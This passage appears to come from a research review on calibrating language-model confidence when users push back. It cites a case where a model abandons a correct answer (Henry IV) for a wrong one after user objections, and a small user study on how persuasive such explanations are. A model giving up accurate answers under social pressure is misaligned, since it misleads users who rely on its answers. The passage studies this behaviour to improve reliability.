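Even a perfect correction may only tell the user that the answer has become less reliable. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model correctly named Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. Its corrected confidence rose from 65% to 75% as it kept that answer through two objections. The model then switched to Henry of Grosmont, who was never king, and its corrected confidence appropriately fell to 44%, but the user still ended up with the wrong name.

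A system that stored earlier answers could detect the drop in confidence and show both names, or look the question up. Otherwise, the benefit depends on what the user does with the lower figure. Sicilia and colleagues tested this with six graduate students, who rated how likely a model's explanation was to change their minds. On a five-point scale, explanations written after a wrong suggestion were 0.39 points more persuasive than others when the model's own confidence rating was hidden, and 0.21 points less persuasive when it was shown. Neither difference was statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether people would use even a well-corrected figure to recognize when the model should have kept its earlier answer.
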